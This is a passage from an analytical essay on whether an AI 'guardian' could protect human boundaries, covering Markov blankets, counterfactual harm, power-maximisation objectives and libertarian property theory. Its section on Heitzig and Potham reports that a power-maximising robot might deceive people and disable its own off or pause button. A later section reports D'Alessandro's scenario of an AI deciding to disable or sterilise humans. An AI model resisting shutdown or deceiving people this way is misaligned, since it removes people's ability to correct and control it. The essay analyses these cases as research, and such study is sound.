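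Influence that arrives through perception doesn't count as infiltration. Suppose the environment can no longer touch the interior bit directly, but writes a message to P, and Ana's interior copies P at the next step. Her interior then matches what the environment sent far more reliably than before. But an observer who knows P can already predict her interior, so knowing the environment's state doesn't improve the prediction, and infiltration is zero. The result is the same for a doctor's advice, a false alarm and a threat. A reader of Lakin's post objects that it "doesn't help very much" to know that an attacker can reach you only through the expected entrance. The reader thinks that with a superintelligent attacker outside, the only responsible choice might be to take in nothing for a very long time.

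Even a bullet might not count as infiltration. Physical influences travel through space, so a bullet must pass through Ana's skin before it reaches her lung. If her boundary is a layer of space and the time steps are short enough, the bullet is already part of the boundary's state when it enters the interior, and infiltration is again zero. Critch leaves the length of the time steps open and doesn't consider it crucial at this stage. He also says that the four parts need not be separate regions of space, so a bullet could instead count as infiltration because it bypasses perception, unlike a sound. But then someone has to decide, for every kind of influence, whether it arrives through perception or bypasses it.

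Swallowed and inhaled substances are especially hard to classify. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, a 2024 exchange between Lakin and davidad, asks which toxins, and how much of them, a person may give someone else before it becomes a violation. The reader mentions exhaled carbon dioxide, a little alcohol and a lot of alcohol, and can't think of one rule that would decide all three cases.

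### Crossings that a decision rule allows

Critch doesn't propose to stop all infiltration. He uses the fourth part of his definition, on decisions, to separate acceptable crossings from violations. A decision rule takes the present interior, actions and perceptions, but not the environment itself, and gives probabilities for the next interior and actions. Critch measures how badly the rule predicts what the system does, for instance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The error can be zero only if infiltration is zero. A low error means the rule describes Ana accurately, though she may still be choosing foolishly.

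In this account, an organism survives as long as its own decisions and its surroundings both leave its decision rule working. Critch illustrates a permissible boundary crossing with Alex and Bailey, two paramecia (single-celled organisms) that open their membranes to exchange DNA. If Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule working, and Bailey opens its membrane according to that rule, then DNA crosses the boundary but Alex does not violate it.

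This test handles medicine and poison better than infiltration does. If Ben puts arsenic in Ana's tea, he fails because the arsenic destroys her decision rule, even though that rule led her to drink it. If he injects her with a cure while she sleeps, her rule keeps working, but he fails because it played no part in the injection. He passes if she asks for the cure.

The test is weaker against deception. When Ben poses as a gas inspector, Ana's decision rule operates normally and leads her to open the door. Ben seems to pass the test, although her invitation isn't valid consent. One could require that her rule receive accurate information, but the rule only describes what she does with the information she receives, so that requirement would have to come from somewhere else.

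Critch suspects that respect for boundaries is a natural point of agreement among living systems, though he labels this as speculation. Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, would like a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary", according to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Lakin's reconstruction of their conversations. Critch's example of the paramecia shows what such a definition should permit but doesn't provide one. The guardian would need to know how Bailey's rule would have responded to an approach that never happened, and how much Alex could shape that response before it stopped being Bailey's.

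### Safety without a theory of the good

Davidad's interest in this work rests on what he calls the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" refers to duties and prohibitions). He supposes that possible futures have a set of features, simple enough for humans to understand, such that we can be reasonably confident humanity survives if all of them stay near zero. Each feature scores zero at best and below zero when something goes wrong. He also supposes that people could keep them near zero with technology within the reach of science. He compares this to protecting someone's hearing, which you can do without understanding music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

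Davidad is looking for a property that follows from the full set of values humanity would endorse after more knowledge and thought, and that implies the AI doesn't kill everyone. He thinks the gap between those two conditions is vast, so some property should fit between them, and boundaries are his leading candidate. The hypothesis is more plausible for a short period than a long one. Davidad is optimistic about finding requirements that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until someone finds a better solution. A system that relied on the same incomplete list of requirements for decades would have far more time to run into something the list omits, which is a serious problem for a permanent guardian.

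In their exchange, Lakin puts four claims to davidad:

- The boundaries in question are those around moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter morally. These are mainly humans, and to some degree animals, plants, nations and institutions.
- Finding the important boundaries and protecting them would achieve much of what "safety" ought to mean.
- This might actually be possible, with Markov blankets as a way to find them.
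- It wouldn't be enough, and the system would need separate instructions about such things as clean air and clean water.

Davidad agrees with all four, though he accepts the first only as an approximation. He also expects boundaries to be useful for modelling the world at several scales, as when engineers divide a fluid into cells and track the flow between them. He ultimately wants to formalise prohibitions on doing harm, on disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, on excluding humans from cooperation. He takes this division from Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, & Cooperation*. He hoped to use the result in his Open Agency Architecture, a plan for safe AI that, according to Lakin, had about £50 million in UK government funding over three years.

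The first claim already contains a moral judgement. Critch's mathematics could apply to a tumour cell's membrane, Ana's skin and her settlement's fence, but it gives no reason to defend Ana instead of the cell. Lakin and davidad supply the reason when they say that the boundaries that matter belong to moral patients. Most people would accept choosing Ana over a tumour cell. They disagree more about choosing between Ana and her settlement, or between humans and animals, and the mathematics doesn't resolve those disagreements.

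Davidad expects his system to leave cancer alone. In Critch's terms, Ana's cancer involves no infiltration, because one part of her interior changes another. The doctor who treats it does cross her boundary, so a guardian that protected only against crossings would treat the doctor as suspect. Davidad would prefer a fuller theory of "boundary protocols", and he gives consent to surgery as his example of why. Critch envisages such protocols, but davidad can't yet see how to formalise them. With them, the guardian would let the doctor in when Ana asked, but it would still let her die if she had no doctor.

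The line between cancer and the harms that davidad's system would prevent is also less sharp than it looks, because some cancers are caused by a virus or radiation that crossed the boundary, perhaps thirty years earlier. A guardian that acted on infiltration would have to stop the virus and the radiation but ignore the tumour they produced. It would also treat sunlight and mosquitoes much as it treated Ben, since the measure doesn't depend on whether a person was responsible. That could be useful in a pandemic, whether or not anyone made the virus, but it goes well beyond a rule against people interfering with one another.

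### Whether a blanket can follow a moving person

In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets*, Demski presented Sam Eisenstat's argument that this approach can't locate people at all. Researchers usually define a Markov blanket on a network of variables joined by arrows that represent causes. In a physical model, each variable might describe one small place at one moment. Suppose Ana comes to a fork in the road and goes left if she hears thunder, and right otherwise. Drawing a blanket around her requires choosing a fixed set of variables. If the set covers only places along the left-hand road, it won't contain her when she goes right. If it covers both roads, it will always contain things that aren't Ana.

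Waiting to see which way Ana goes won't help him, because a blanket describes the probabilities before anyone learns the outcome. He could use a model with a variable for Ana herself, wherever she is. But to build that model he must already know how to pick her out, so he no longer needs the blanket.

John Wentworth, who also studies how to define agents mathematically, replied that the argument works only against blankets made of fixed pieces of a network. Under his more general definition, any random variable can serve as a blanket if the inside and outside are independent given its value. The temperature of Ana's skin is such a variable, and it is well defined wherever her skin is. Demski accepted this and wrote in an added note that his essay had relied on the unnecessary assumption that blankets must fit neatly into a causal model. Lakin removed the criticism from his own post.

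The retraction leaves a problem for Critch's version in particular, which has to tell inputs from outputs to divide the boundary into perception and action. Demski worries that researchers may lose that ability when they give up the underlying causal network. Wentworth himself thinks the simplest setup still lacks something about where the agent is. His blanket can follow Ana whichever road she takes, but nobody in the discussion shows how to separate inputs from outputs once it does.

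Demski notes in a footnote that if an observer knows the value of every variable, no variable can tell him anything new about another, so any set is trivially a blanket. Lakin suggests something similar about people. Others are sovereign from your point of view only as far as you lack information about what is inside them, and if you could scan and simulate someone's brain, the idea of their boundary would no longer hold. This difficulty matters more for a guardian than for a human scientist, because a superintelligence might come close to having that much information. Davidad tentatively suggests using boundaries to identify the humans, then treating them as players in a cooperative game, even if the AI could predict them well enough to see them as scripted characters. He says he hasn't thought much about it. It would be a reasonable policy, but the AI's makers would be choosing it out of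 respect for people, since the information available to the AI wouldn't require it.

Philosophers had meanwhile been arguing about Markov blankets for other reasons. The neuroscientist Karl Friston holds that living things keep themselves going by minimising free energy, which is roughly how much their observations surprise them, and he and his followers place a Markov blanket at the edge of each one. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this literature conflates two ideas. A "Pearl blanket", named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, is a feature of a scientist's model, useful for calculation. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real edge in the world. They argue that the mathematics justifies only Pearl blankets, and that the case for Friston blankets rests mostly on added assumptions about reality.

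Unlike Friston, Critch thinks that many organisms settle for what is good enough instead of minimising anything, and that they survive by continuing to function as decision-makers, not by avoiding surprise. But he too wants to find real boundaries, so he faces the same dilemma. His added assumptions include the division into perception and action, the decision rule, and the distribution over histories. A defender can reasonably reply that added assumptions needn't be arbitrary, and that a river is real even though geographers choose how to map it. That reply is good enough for biology, where a different choice only leads to a different model. But when a guardian uses force on one side of a boundary and not on the other, the people this disadvantages will want to know why its makers chose that model.

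A Markov blanket also fits too many things. According to *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, by the philosopher Andy Clark, the Markov property does not identify a unique or stationary boundary. A comment on *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* points out that a rock also has a fairly clear boundary, which often lasts longer than an animal's. Another reader replies that a hammer destroys the rock's boundary for good, while an injured person goes on existing. Critch's fourth property, which concerns decisions, again captures a difference that the blanket alone misses, because a rock makes no decisions that preserve its boundary.

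### Measuring harm instead

Infiltration can't distinguish medicine from poison, so one could measure harm directly. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) does this by comparing what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. In its example, a disease kills half of those who have it. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. The survival rates are equal, but doctors prefer Treatment 1 because it never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived.

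For an action a with outcome y, and leaving aside the patient's circumstances, they define harm as

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max{0, U(y*) − U(y)}

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that might have followed from a default action, and U is the person's own utility. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, expected harm is the probability that the patient dies but would have lived under the default. With no treatment as the default, Treatment 1 has an expected harm of zero and Treatment 2 of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. The benefits are 0.3 and 0.4, so the net gain is 0.3 either way. An agent that maximises expected utility can't tell the treatments apart, but one that subtracts an extra penalty for harm will choose the first.

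The difference can be large in practice. When Richens and colleagues applied the measure to trial data on the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment's effect by only 2%. They also prove that any objective that scores only actions and outcomes, and ignores what would have happened otherwise, will favour needlessly harmful actions after some change in the environment if outcomes matter enough to the person. Retraining the system in the new environment doesn't prevent this. The theorem uses their own definition of harm, but it suggests that a guardian couldn't learn to avoid harm just from people's approval or disapproval of the results.

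To use the formula, someone must supply a utility function and a default action. The utility is the patient's own and not the designer's, which makes the first requirement a smaller concession, but the guardian would still have to know what everyone wants, which davidad hoped to avoid. The default action matters even more. If the default is to do nothing, a guardian that lets Ana die of a treatable disease has done her no harm. If the default is Treatment 1, the same inaction has an expected harm of 0.3, because 30% of patients would die untreated but live with the treatment. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), propose a rival definition that uses a default level of utility and counts a person as harmed only if she falls below it. Designers would still have to specify that level. Richens and colleagues argue that the rival definition sometimes implies harm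 where there is none, and that it is too hard to compute for any but simple models.

Interference can also occur without harm. If Ben picks Ana's lock, looks around and leaves without her finding out, she may be no worse off, but he has still broken into her house. A guardian that measured only harm would then have no reason to object.

### Measuring what people are able to do

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid the need to know what anyone wants. They would have an AI increase people's power, by which they mean the range of goals each person could reach. For each possible goal g, the system estimates v(g), the probability that the person would reach it if she had that goal, given her mistakes, her habits and the behaviour of others. Her power in bits is

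W = log₂ Σ v(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all her possible goals and ζ is greater than 1, which rewards reliability. Take ζ = 2. If Ana can choose between two certain outcomes, the sum is 2 and her power is one bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1 and her power is zero.

This measure separates poison from medicine without a utility function, because a sick or dead person can reach fewer goals. It also covers cancer, since a system that maximised Ana's power would try to treat the tumour wherever it came from. But the system would have no special reason to stay outside her boundary, except where crossing it left her less able to do things.

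The method of adding up people's power shows how far this is from a rule of non-interference. With the parameter values Heitzig and Potham favour, and ignoring changes over time, society's score at a given moment rises when the sum of 1/X falls, where X is each person's effective number of reachable goals. Suppose Ana has 100 options and Ben has 2. Cutting Ana's options to 50 raises the sum by 0.01, and giving Ben a third option lowers it by about 0.17, so the system would take half of Ana's options to give Ben one more. A person's last choice gets some extra protection, because if everyone has at least two options, no gain to one other person can make up for reducing someone to a single option. But gains to several people can. Cutting one person from 2 options to 1 raises the sum by 0.5, while taking two others from 2 options to 100 lowers it by 0.98. Power is therefore a goal to maximise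 at every level, and Nozick's objection to using one person for the sake of another applies in full.

Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world in which a locked door kept a simulated human from most of the grid. The robot didn't know where the human wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. The experiment shows that the objective can produce helpful behaviour, but because it involved only one human and a few cells, it shows little about how the objective would work in a society.

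The paper's results for other situations are more mixed. The robot would make clear commitments about how it will respond to commands, and would ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. In one simple case, with a human who errs 10% of the time, it asks twice before it obeys. But it might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them reach their goals. It would usually disable a button that destroyed it, since people would lose its help. If it considered itself very useful, it might disable the pause button too. The paper calls for independent attempts to break the whole approach, and acknowledges that the approach may run into disputes about who counts as human.

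The measure gives no particular goal special weight, but it isn't neutral either, because it assumes that more options are better than fewer. If Ana wants to take a lifelong religious vow, much of its meaning for her may lie in the options it rules out. A system that cared about her future power would have a reason to delay her or talk her out of it. The elders of her settlement would see this, with some justification, as a hostile view of the good life.

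### The search for boundaries in data, up to 2026

Researchers have also tried to find agents without being told where to look, as a guardian would need to do before protecting them. DeepMind (2022) proposed a causal definition, under which an agent is a system that adapts its behaviour when the effects of its actions change. An experimenter can test for this by changing those effects and observing the response. This avoids some problems with purely statistical blankets, which depend on what happened while the data were being collected. But a guardian that ran such experiments on people would cross their boundaries in the process of finding them.

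*Unsupervised Agent Discovery* (Zarncke, 2025) uses a statistical method to find agents. Its program groups variables that carry information about one another, checks whether each group has an approximate Markov blanket, and starts again with fewer groups if the check fails. Zarncke tested it on simulated data from simple machines in a shared environment. When the machines interacted or shared resources, the program quickly merged them into one agent. It also merged machines that behaved identically, such as separate solar panels responding to the same sun. The method needs a lot of data, and Zarncke says it can't yet find agents in real-world data.

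This merging could undermine the right to leave. Ana shares meals, money and prayers with her settlement, and the elders decide much of what she does. The more they control her, the harder it is for a program like Zarncke's to distinguish her from them. It might classify the whole settlement as one agent and her departure as damage to that agent. A guardian meant to protect dissenters would then work worst for those with the least independence. Better algorithms may reduce the problem, but someone will still have to specify that Ana counts as a person even when the statistics point to the group as the agent.

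More recent proposals treat boundaries as a matter of degree, or look for the scale at which they appear. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025) replaces the all-or-nothing blanket with a number between 0 and 1 that varies from place to place. In that account, Friston's theory of perception and action applies only where the number is below 1, because a system completely sealed off from its surroundings could neither perceive them nor act on them. A working draft from February 2026, *Identifying Agentic Substructures via Causal Emergence and Graph Learning*, argues that in systems shaped by selection, blankets form at the scale where the parts have the most causal power. If so, that might be a reason to prefer an animal's boundary to that of one of its cells. It wouldn't settle every choice between a person and her community, because selection may have shaped both.

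As of 2026, these methods can find approximate boundaries in simulations, but none has reliably located people in the real world. They also do not yet provide the definition Demski wanted, of an agent that is trying not to violate someone else's boundary. A guardian could use better methods to find where Ana ends and Ben begins, but it would still have to know which of the many ways Ben affects Ana each day require her permission.

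## What counts as interference, and from what starting point

The guardian could decide which of Ben's effects on Ana need her permission by treating her boundary as a property right. Ana owns her body and her house, so anything that enters either one without her consent is interference. The guardian then only has to determine whether this happened, not whether it harmed her.

### Small crossings

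David Friedman, himself a libertarian, shows in *The Machinery of Freedom* (1995) that this test forbids almost everything. If Ben fires a thousand-megawatt laser at Ana's front door, he plainly violates her rights. If he turns the beam down to the brightness of a torch, photons still land on her property, and an absolute right doesn't depend on the number of photons. By the same reasoning, Ben would need permission to switch on a lamp from everyone who can see his window, even through a telescope. He would also need his neighbours' permission to breathe out, because carbon dioxide is a pollutant.

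One fix is to count only significant crossings, which requires someone to decide which ones are significant. Ana could still forbid the lamp if the decision were hers, and if anyone else decides by weighing how much a crossing matters, the rule depends on consequences after all. Another fix is to say that people tacitly permit one another's small crossings, since everyone makes them. Friedman replies that one can argue just as plausibly that everyone consents to taxes by using government services.

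The makers of a guardian could ban every crossing, but that would make ordinary life impossible. If they set a threshold instead, they would have to judge how much each kind of crossing matters, which the rule was supposed to avoid.

The economist Murray Rothbard (1982), in *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, counts only physical invasions as interference, which is the best-known libertarian answer. A man who loses customers to a seller of better razor blades has no complaint, because he owns his blades but not what other people will pay for them. Rothbard also rejects laws against defamation, since a reputation consists of other people's opinions. He treats things that physically cross onto someone's property differently depending on whether the owner can sense them. Smoke, stench and a car on the lawn interfere with her use of her property, so they count as invasions even without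 proof of harm. Radio waves and low-level radiation pass through her house without her noticing, so they count as invasions only if she proves beyond reasonable doubt that they harm her.

This deals with breath and radio, but it is less helpful with Ben's lamp, which Ana can see. Noise is also a problem. Rothbard says that nobody has a right to live as if in a soundproofed room and that only excessive noise counts, "however vague the concept". In practice, he relies on what people in a district can reasonably expect, so the guardian would need to know each district's customs and decide when they had changed.

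The test also depends on whose reactions count. Gene Callahan, whose objection appears in *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard’s Critics Actually Read* (2015), asks what happened to the principle that value is subjective. Rothbard relies on that principle against other economists, yet here he says that radio waves don't impair anyone's enjoyment of her home. If Ana hates the thought of them, they do impair hers. A defence of Rothbard published by FEE, a libertarian foundation, answers that he had already distinguished trespass from nuisance on other grounds and didn't invent the distinction to escape this problem. That shows he wasn't improvising, but it doesn't settle whether the guardian should treat the radio waves as interference with Ana.

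A superintelligence could probably watch people without their noticing, and so could anyone it allowed to own the right equipment. If a crossing counts as interference only when it is perceptible or provably harmful, Ben is allowed to scan Ana's bedroom through the wall every night.

Another libertarian philosopher, Eric Mack, argues in *Elbow Room for Rights* (2015) that rights exist to let people live their own lives, and therefore shouldn't be defined so strictly that no one can act without violating them. In his view, small intrusions that come with the ordinary use of one's own body and property don't violate anyone's rights. This is a better reason for allowing the lamp than the weakness of the human eye. But "ordinary use" is different for a monk, a drummer and a pig farmer, so whoever defines it decides which of them has to move.

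David Sobel, in *Backing Away from Libertarian Self-Ownership* (2012), argues that the usual repairs require libertarians to give up more than they expect. If Ana's right is equally strong against every intrusion, a speck of soot is as forbidden as a punch. If its strength varies with what is at stake for her, the soot becomes permissible, but taking a pound from a millionaire to save a child's sight may become permissible too. A libertarian can reply that the soot is a side effect of Ben living his life, while the tax takes Ana's property in order to use it. This difference is real and fits Nozick's objection to using one person for the sake of another. It also means that the guardian must consider a person's reason for crossing a boundary as well as what crossed it.

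### A furnace and a million people

Risk makes the dilemma harder, because most people exposed to a risk are never harmed by it. Friedman imagines Russian roulette in which the player points the gun at someone else. If the gun has six chambers, that person may obviously knock it away. An absolute right would let them do the same even if it had a million chambers. It would also require the pilot of a private plane with a thousand-mile range to get permission from everyone living within that range, because the plane has a tiny chance of crashing through any of their roofs.

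Suppose Ben runs a glass furnace in a city of a million people. Over the furnace's lifetime, its fumes give each resident a one-in-ten-million chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 1,000,000 × 1/10,000,000 = 0.1. If the risks are independent, there is roughly a 90% chance that nobody dies. The guardian could forbid the furnace, permit it if Ben pays compensation, or permit it because the risk to each person is low enough.

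If the guardian forbids the furnace unless everyone agrees, each of the million people has a veto. Even if 99.9% say yes, the other thousand can block it, and some may refuse only because they hope Ben will pay them to agree. The same rule would close every bakery and cancel every bus. Peter Railton argued in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* (1985) that natural property rights, taken literally, rule out nearly all pollution and risk, and that their defenders can relax them only by bringing in considerations from outside the theory.

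In the fourth chapter of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asks why a society shouldn't permit every crossing as long as the victim is paid enough to be no worse off. One reason is fear. If anyone may break Ana's arm for a fee, she will be afraid beforehand, and so will people whose arms are never broken. Another reason is that the payment only returns Ana to where she started, while Ben keeps the whole gain. If he had to ask first, she could hold out for a share. Nozick is more willing to allow compensated crossings when they cause no such fear and asking beforehand would be impossible or very expensive. For pollution, he suggests permitting activities whose benefits exceed their costs, including the cost of the pollution, and having the polluters pay the people they affect.

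Ben's furnace seems to fit. Few people worry much about a risk of one in ten million, and negotiating with a million people would cost more than the glass is worth. Paying everyone £1 would cost Ben £1 million, which values each expected death at £10 million. But the right payment differs from person to person. Ana has weak lungs and wants £50, and a poor man across the street would take five pence. A flat rate leaves Ana worse off than before, so it does not compensate her in Nozick's sense. Individual rates require the guardian to know how much each person would accept.

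Making Ben pay only when someone dies doesn't work well either. Money can't compensate the dead. Thousands of people in a city that size also die every year from lung disease and cancer, so no family could show that Ben's fumes were to blame, and under Rothbard's standard of proof he would never pay anything. A guardian might be able to trace the fatal particle, which would at least show which family Ben owes.

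Advanced technology also weakens Nozick's reason for not asking first, which is that negotiation can be impractical. If each citizen had an AI representative, Ben could make a million offers in a second, and that problem would disappear. But a thousand people would still refuse, and the guardian would still have to give them a veto or override them.

A threshold avoids both the vetoes and the payments. Suppose the guardian permits any activity that gives no one more than a one-in-a-million chance of death. Ben's furnace passes easily, and so does every other furnace like it, but a hundred of them together would give each resident a one-in-100,000 chance of death and kill ten people on average. Ben could also divide a dangerous factory into many small ones, each below the limit. The guardian can prevent both problems by limiting the total risk each person faces instead. Then the first ten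 furnaces use up the allowance, the owner of the eleventh may not do what the other ten do, and someone has to decide who gets the ten places.

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, also points out that a threshold gives an AI no basis for choosing between two acts that both exceed it. If the AI must cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction, the threshold does not distinguish between them. He reports that no theory of how to combine prohibitions with risk is widely accepted.

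In *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, Joshua Rabinowitz traces part of the difficulty to the fact that Nozick builds his theory of rights from people's beliefs about simple cases, in which one person confronts another in a world with plenty of resources and no institutions. People have firm beliefs about Ben swinging a fist at Ana, but hardly anyone has firm beliefs about an action that spreads a small risk of death over a million strangers, with a tenth of a death expected in total.

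Rothbard again has a cleaner answer, but a guardian that followed it would be dangerous. He allows force only against an overt act, and quotes the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who holds that an act must be more than "risky" and must show a specific intent to commit a crime. This separates Friedman's gunman from his pilot. If the fumes from Ben's furnace are imperceptible, he could run it until someone proved that they had hurt her. Rothbard himself condemns building codes as an invasion of the rights of builders whose buildings haven't collapsed. A guardian that followed him would have to let a careless laboratory breed a lethal virus until some of it escaped. Neyman's ban on training uncontrolled AIs would be illegitimate for the same reason.

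Nozick takes a more moderate view of preventive bans. He thinks those who forbid someone a risky but important activity owe that person compensation, and his example is an epileptic barred from driving. By that reasoning, a guardian that stopped Ana from training an AI in her basement would owe her compensation, but none of the five designs provides for it.

Friedman notes that a court that convicts people when it is 98% sure will punish some who are innocent, and that the principle of non-coercion doesn't determine how sure the court should be. The guardian would face this question every time it acted on a prediction. It would never stop anyone if it waited for certainty, but acting with less would mean sometimes using force against people who were never going to do anything wrong.

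For the furnace, the most defensible policy is probably to limit each person's total risk and pay those who bear it. People could still bake bread and fly planes, and no one would bear too much of the danger. But the designers would have to choose the limit and the size of the payments, and a community that prizes safety would choose differently from one that prizes industry. The guardian can leave these choices to a community's members if the fumes stay inside it, but not if they drift across a border.

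### When every act has remote victims

In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill consider the effects of ordinary acts over centuries. As D'Alessandro sets it out, their reasoning starts from two beliefs that many opponents of utilitarianism share: that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, and that the reasons against doing harm are stronger than the reasons against allowing it.

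Suppose Ana drives to the shop and holds up a bus for ten seconds. Some passengers get home slightly later, conceive at a slightly different moment, and have a different child from the one they would have had. That child grows up, affects when other people conceive, and has descendants. Ana has helped to cause all these people to exist, and so has helped to cause everything they will suffer and inflict. She has also helped to cause their joys, but if harms count for much more than benefits, the joys are unlikely to make up for the harms. If she stays at home, other people will exist and suffer, but she will only have allowed it. So she should stay at home and do as little as possible.

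Mogensen and MacAskill want people who hold the two beliefs either to revise them or to accept that morality requires us to devote ourselves to improving the distant future. They don't recommend paralysis. The argument seems to threaten a rule of consent even more than the beliefs they discuss, because the people Ana's drive will affect in 200 years can't consent to it. If remote effects count as interference, the guardian must keep everyone indoors. It must also refrain from acting itself, since stopping a burglary changes the timing of events just as delaying a bus does.

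D'Alessandro thinks Charlotte Unruh has the right reply. Unruh argues that when an act doesn't increase anyone's risk of harm beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. As far as Ana can tell, her drive is as likely to spare any given person a disaster as to cause one. Ana raises nobody's risk, so she has no special reason to stay at home.

This reply works well for human beings, but it depends on what they don't know. A guardian would know more, and might predict that if Ana brakes at the next corner, a cyclist three streets away will probably die. On the guardian's information, her braking does raise the cyclist's risk. The same problem arises with Ben's furnace. As far as Ben knows, it exposes everybody to a risk of one in ten million. A being that could predict the wind and the state of every lung would foresee either no death or the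 death of one particular person, so a threshold would be of little use to it. Nobody can say how far such foresight would reach. Conceptions and weather are so sensitive to small disturbances that even a superintelligence would probably lose track of most effects within weeks. Unruh's reply would then still work for the distant future, but the problem would remain for the near future.

The guardian could judge people by what they themselves could have known. Ana would then do nothing wrong by braking, and the cyclist would die without any violation for the guardian to prevent. The guardian could warn her, but she would then know about the cyclist, and braking would become a serious risk that she knowingly imposes on him. A guardian that warned everyone about everything it foresaw would turn many innocent acts into violations. The guardian would need a further rule about when to warn people,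 which the idea of non-interference doesn't supply.

The superintelligence could also ignore any effect that passes through another person's free choice, as the law often does. Ana isn't responsible for what a stranger's grandchild decides to do. This rule would exclude most remote effects and is probably the best protection against paralysis. But it would also protect someone who starts a panic, or who sells a bomb to a man who has said he will use it, unless the designers add exceptions for incitement and complicity.

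D'Alessandro worries more about an AI that acts on such arguments than about one that does nothing. Some philosophers hold that an agent should break a rule now if this prevents it from breaking the same rule more often later. An AI that followed them, and that regarded creating people as harming them without consent, might expect humans to use it to fill the galaxy with new minds, and could decide to disable or sterilise the humans first. A person who reached that conclusion would usually take it as proof that something was wrong with the theory, but D'Alessandro doubts that we can rely on an AI to do the same. His scenario is a series of philosophical possibilities rather than a finding about any existing system, but it gives designers a reason to examine a rule's strangest implications before they build an unstoppable AI to enforce it.

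He thinks that libertarian theories, which forbid using people without their consent, may escape this danger, because creating a person isn't obviously using her. But they face other dangers, and he mentions an owner who has acquired the whole supply of something vital and a hobbyist who engineers a virus in a garage. Many libertarians would restrict property rights in such cases, but he can't see which of their principles would prevent the catastrophes and still leave a strong right of self-ownership.

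### Who was there first

The furnace owners needed someone to allocate the ten places, and even Ana's smallest complaint against Ben depends on an allocation, because he trespasses in her garden only if the garden is hers. The guardian judges interference against a baseline, which is the starting allocation of bodies, goods, territory and rights. The baseline therefore determines who counts as the intruder.

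The economist Ronald Coase showed how much depends on the starting point in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). He discusses an English court case in which a confectioner had used noisy machinery in his kitchen for many years. A doctor who had moved in next door then built a consulting room against the kitchen wall, and found that he couldn't hear his patients' chests over the noise. The court ruled for the doctor. The noise had harmed him, but stopping the machinery to protect him would harm the confectioner. Each man's use of his property prevented the other's, and the noise became a problem only because both were there.

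Coase also argued that if bargaining costs nothing, the same activity will go ahead whichever party has the right. Rothbard explains this with a railway whose smoke does $100,000 of damage to a farmer's orchard. If a device to stop the smoke costs $80,000, the railway will buy it to avoid paying damages if the farmer has the right to clean air, and the farmer will pay for it if the railway has the right to emit smoke. If the device costs $120,000, nobody will install it in either case.

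Rothbard rejects the conclusion that the initial allotment of rights makes no difference. The railway and the farmer care a great deal about which of them pays. The farmer may love his orchard so much that he wouldn't give it up for less than $1 million, though he could never raise $1 million to buy off the railway. In that case, the trees survive only if he had the right to begin with. Rothbard adds that efficiency is an ethical standard, so an economist who assigns rights by it is not being neutral. He says openly that the laws his own side favors aren't free of values either, since a law against invading Ana's property implies that the property is justly hers.

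Some critics argue that enforcing property is itself interference. The American lawyer Robert Hale made the case in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). A man with no property is surrounded by food that the law forbids him to eat. To get any, he must accept an owner's terms, and the police will stop him if he takes it without agreeing to them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen gave the example of someone who wants to pitch a tent in another person's large back garden. If he tries, the state will remove him by force. The state may be right to do this, but it is still stopping him from doing what he wants.

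Defenders of property reply that removing a trespasser isn't interference, because he had no right to be there. Cohen answers that this makes the argument circular. If "interference" means crossing a boundary that someone rightfully owns, one can't defend ownership by saying that it protects people from interference. The reply can still succeed if there is an independent reason to think the garden belongs to its owner. But the defense then depends on that reason rather than on protection from interference, and the guardian's makers have to supply the reason.

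Bodies are the easiest part of the baseline to agree on. Almost everyone accepts that Ana's kidneys are hers, whatever they think about land. But a guardian that protected only bodies would be of little use to her, because she also needs somewhere to be. If other people own all the land, she can't stand, sleep or wash anywhere without permission, and the guardian will remove her each time someone withdraws it.

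The simplest starting point is the set of boundaries the law already recognises. A reader of *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* observes that people must choose the boundaries of property and municipalities, which vary with culture and local law, and suggests building systems to match those now protected by law. This would make a guardian much easier to introduce. But existing boundaries also include the results of conquest, fraud and slavery, and Nozick himself held that a theory of just holdings needs a principle for correcting past injustice. People can now reopen questions about who should hold what through courts, elections and sometimes revolts. A guardian that treats every unauthorised change as a violation would let them do so only with the current holders' consent.

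### Things that nobody owns yet

Beyond Earth, there are few existing property holdings to use as a starting point. In *Getting the Property Problem Wrong*, Friedman says that libertarians can easily explain how someone comes to own a train, which people made, but struggle to explain how anyone comes to own land, which nobody made. John Locke's answer was that a person acquires land by mixing labour with it. In his book, Friedman accepts that clearing a forest might entitle Ben to the value he added, but he can't see how it entitles Ben to keep Ana from walking where she could always walk before.

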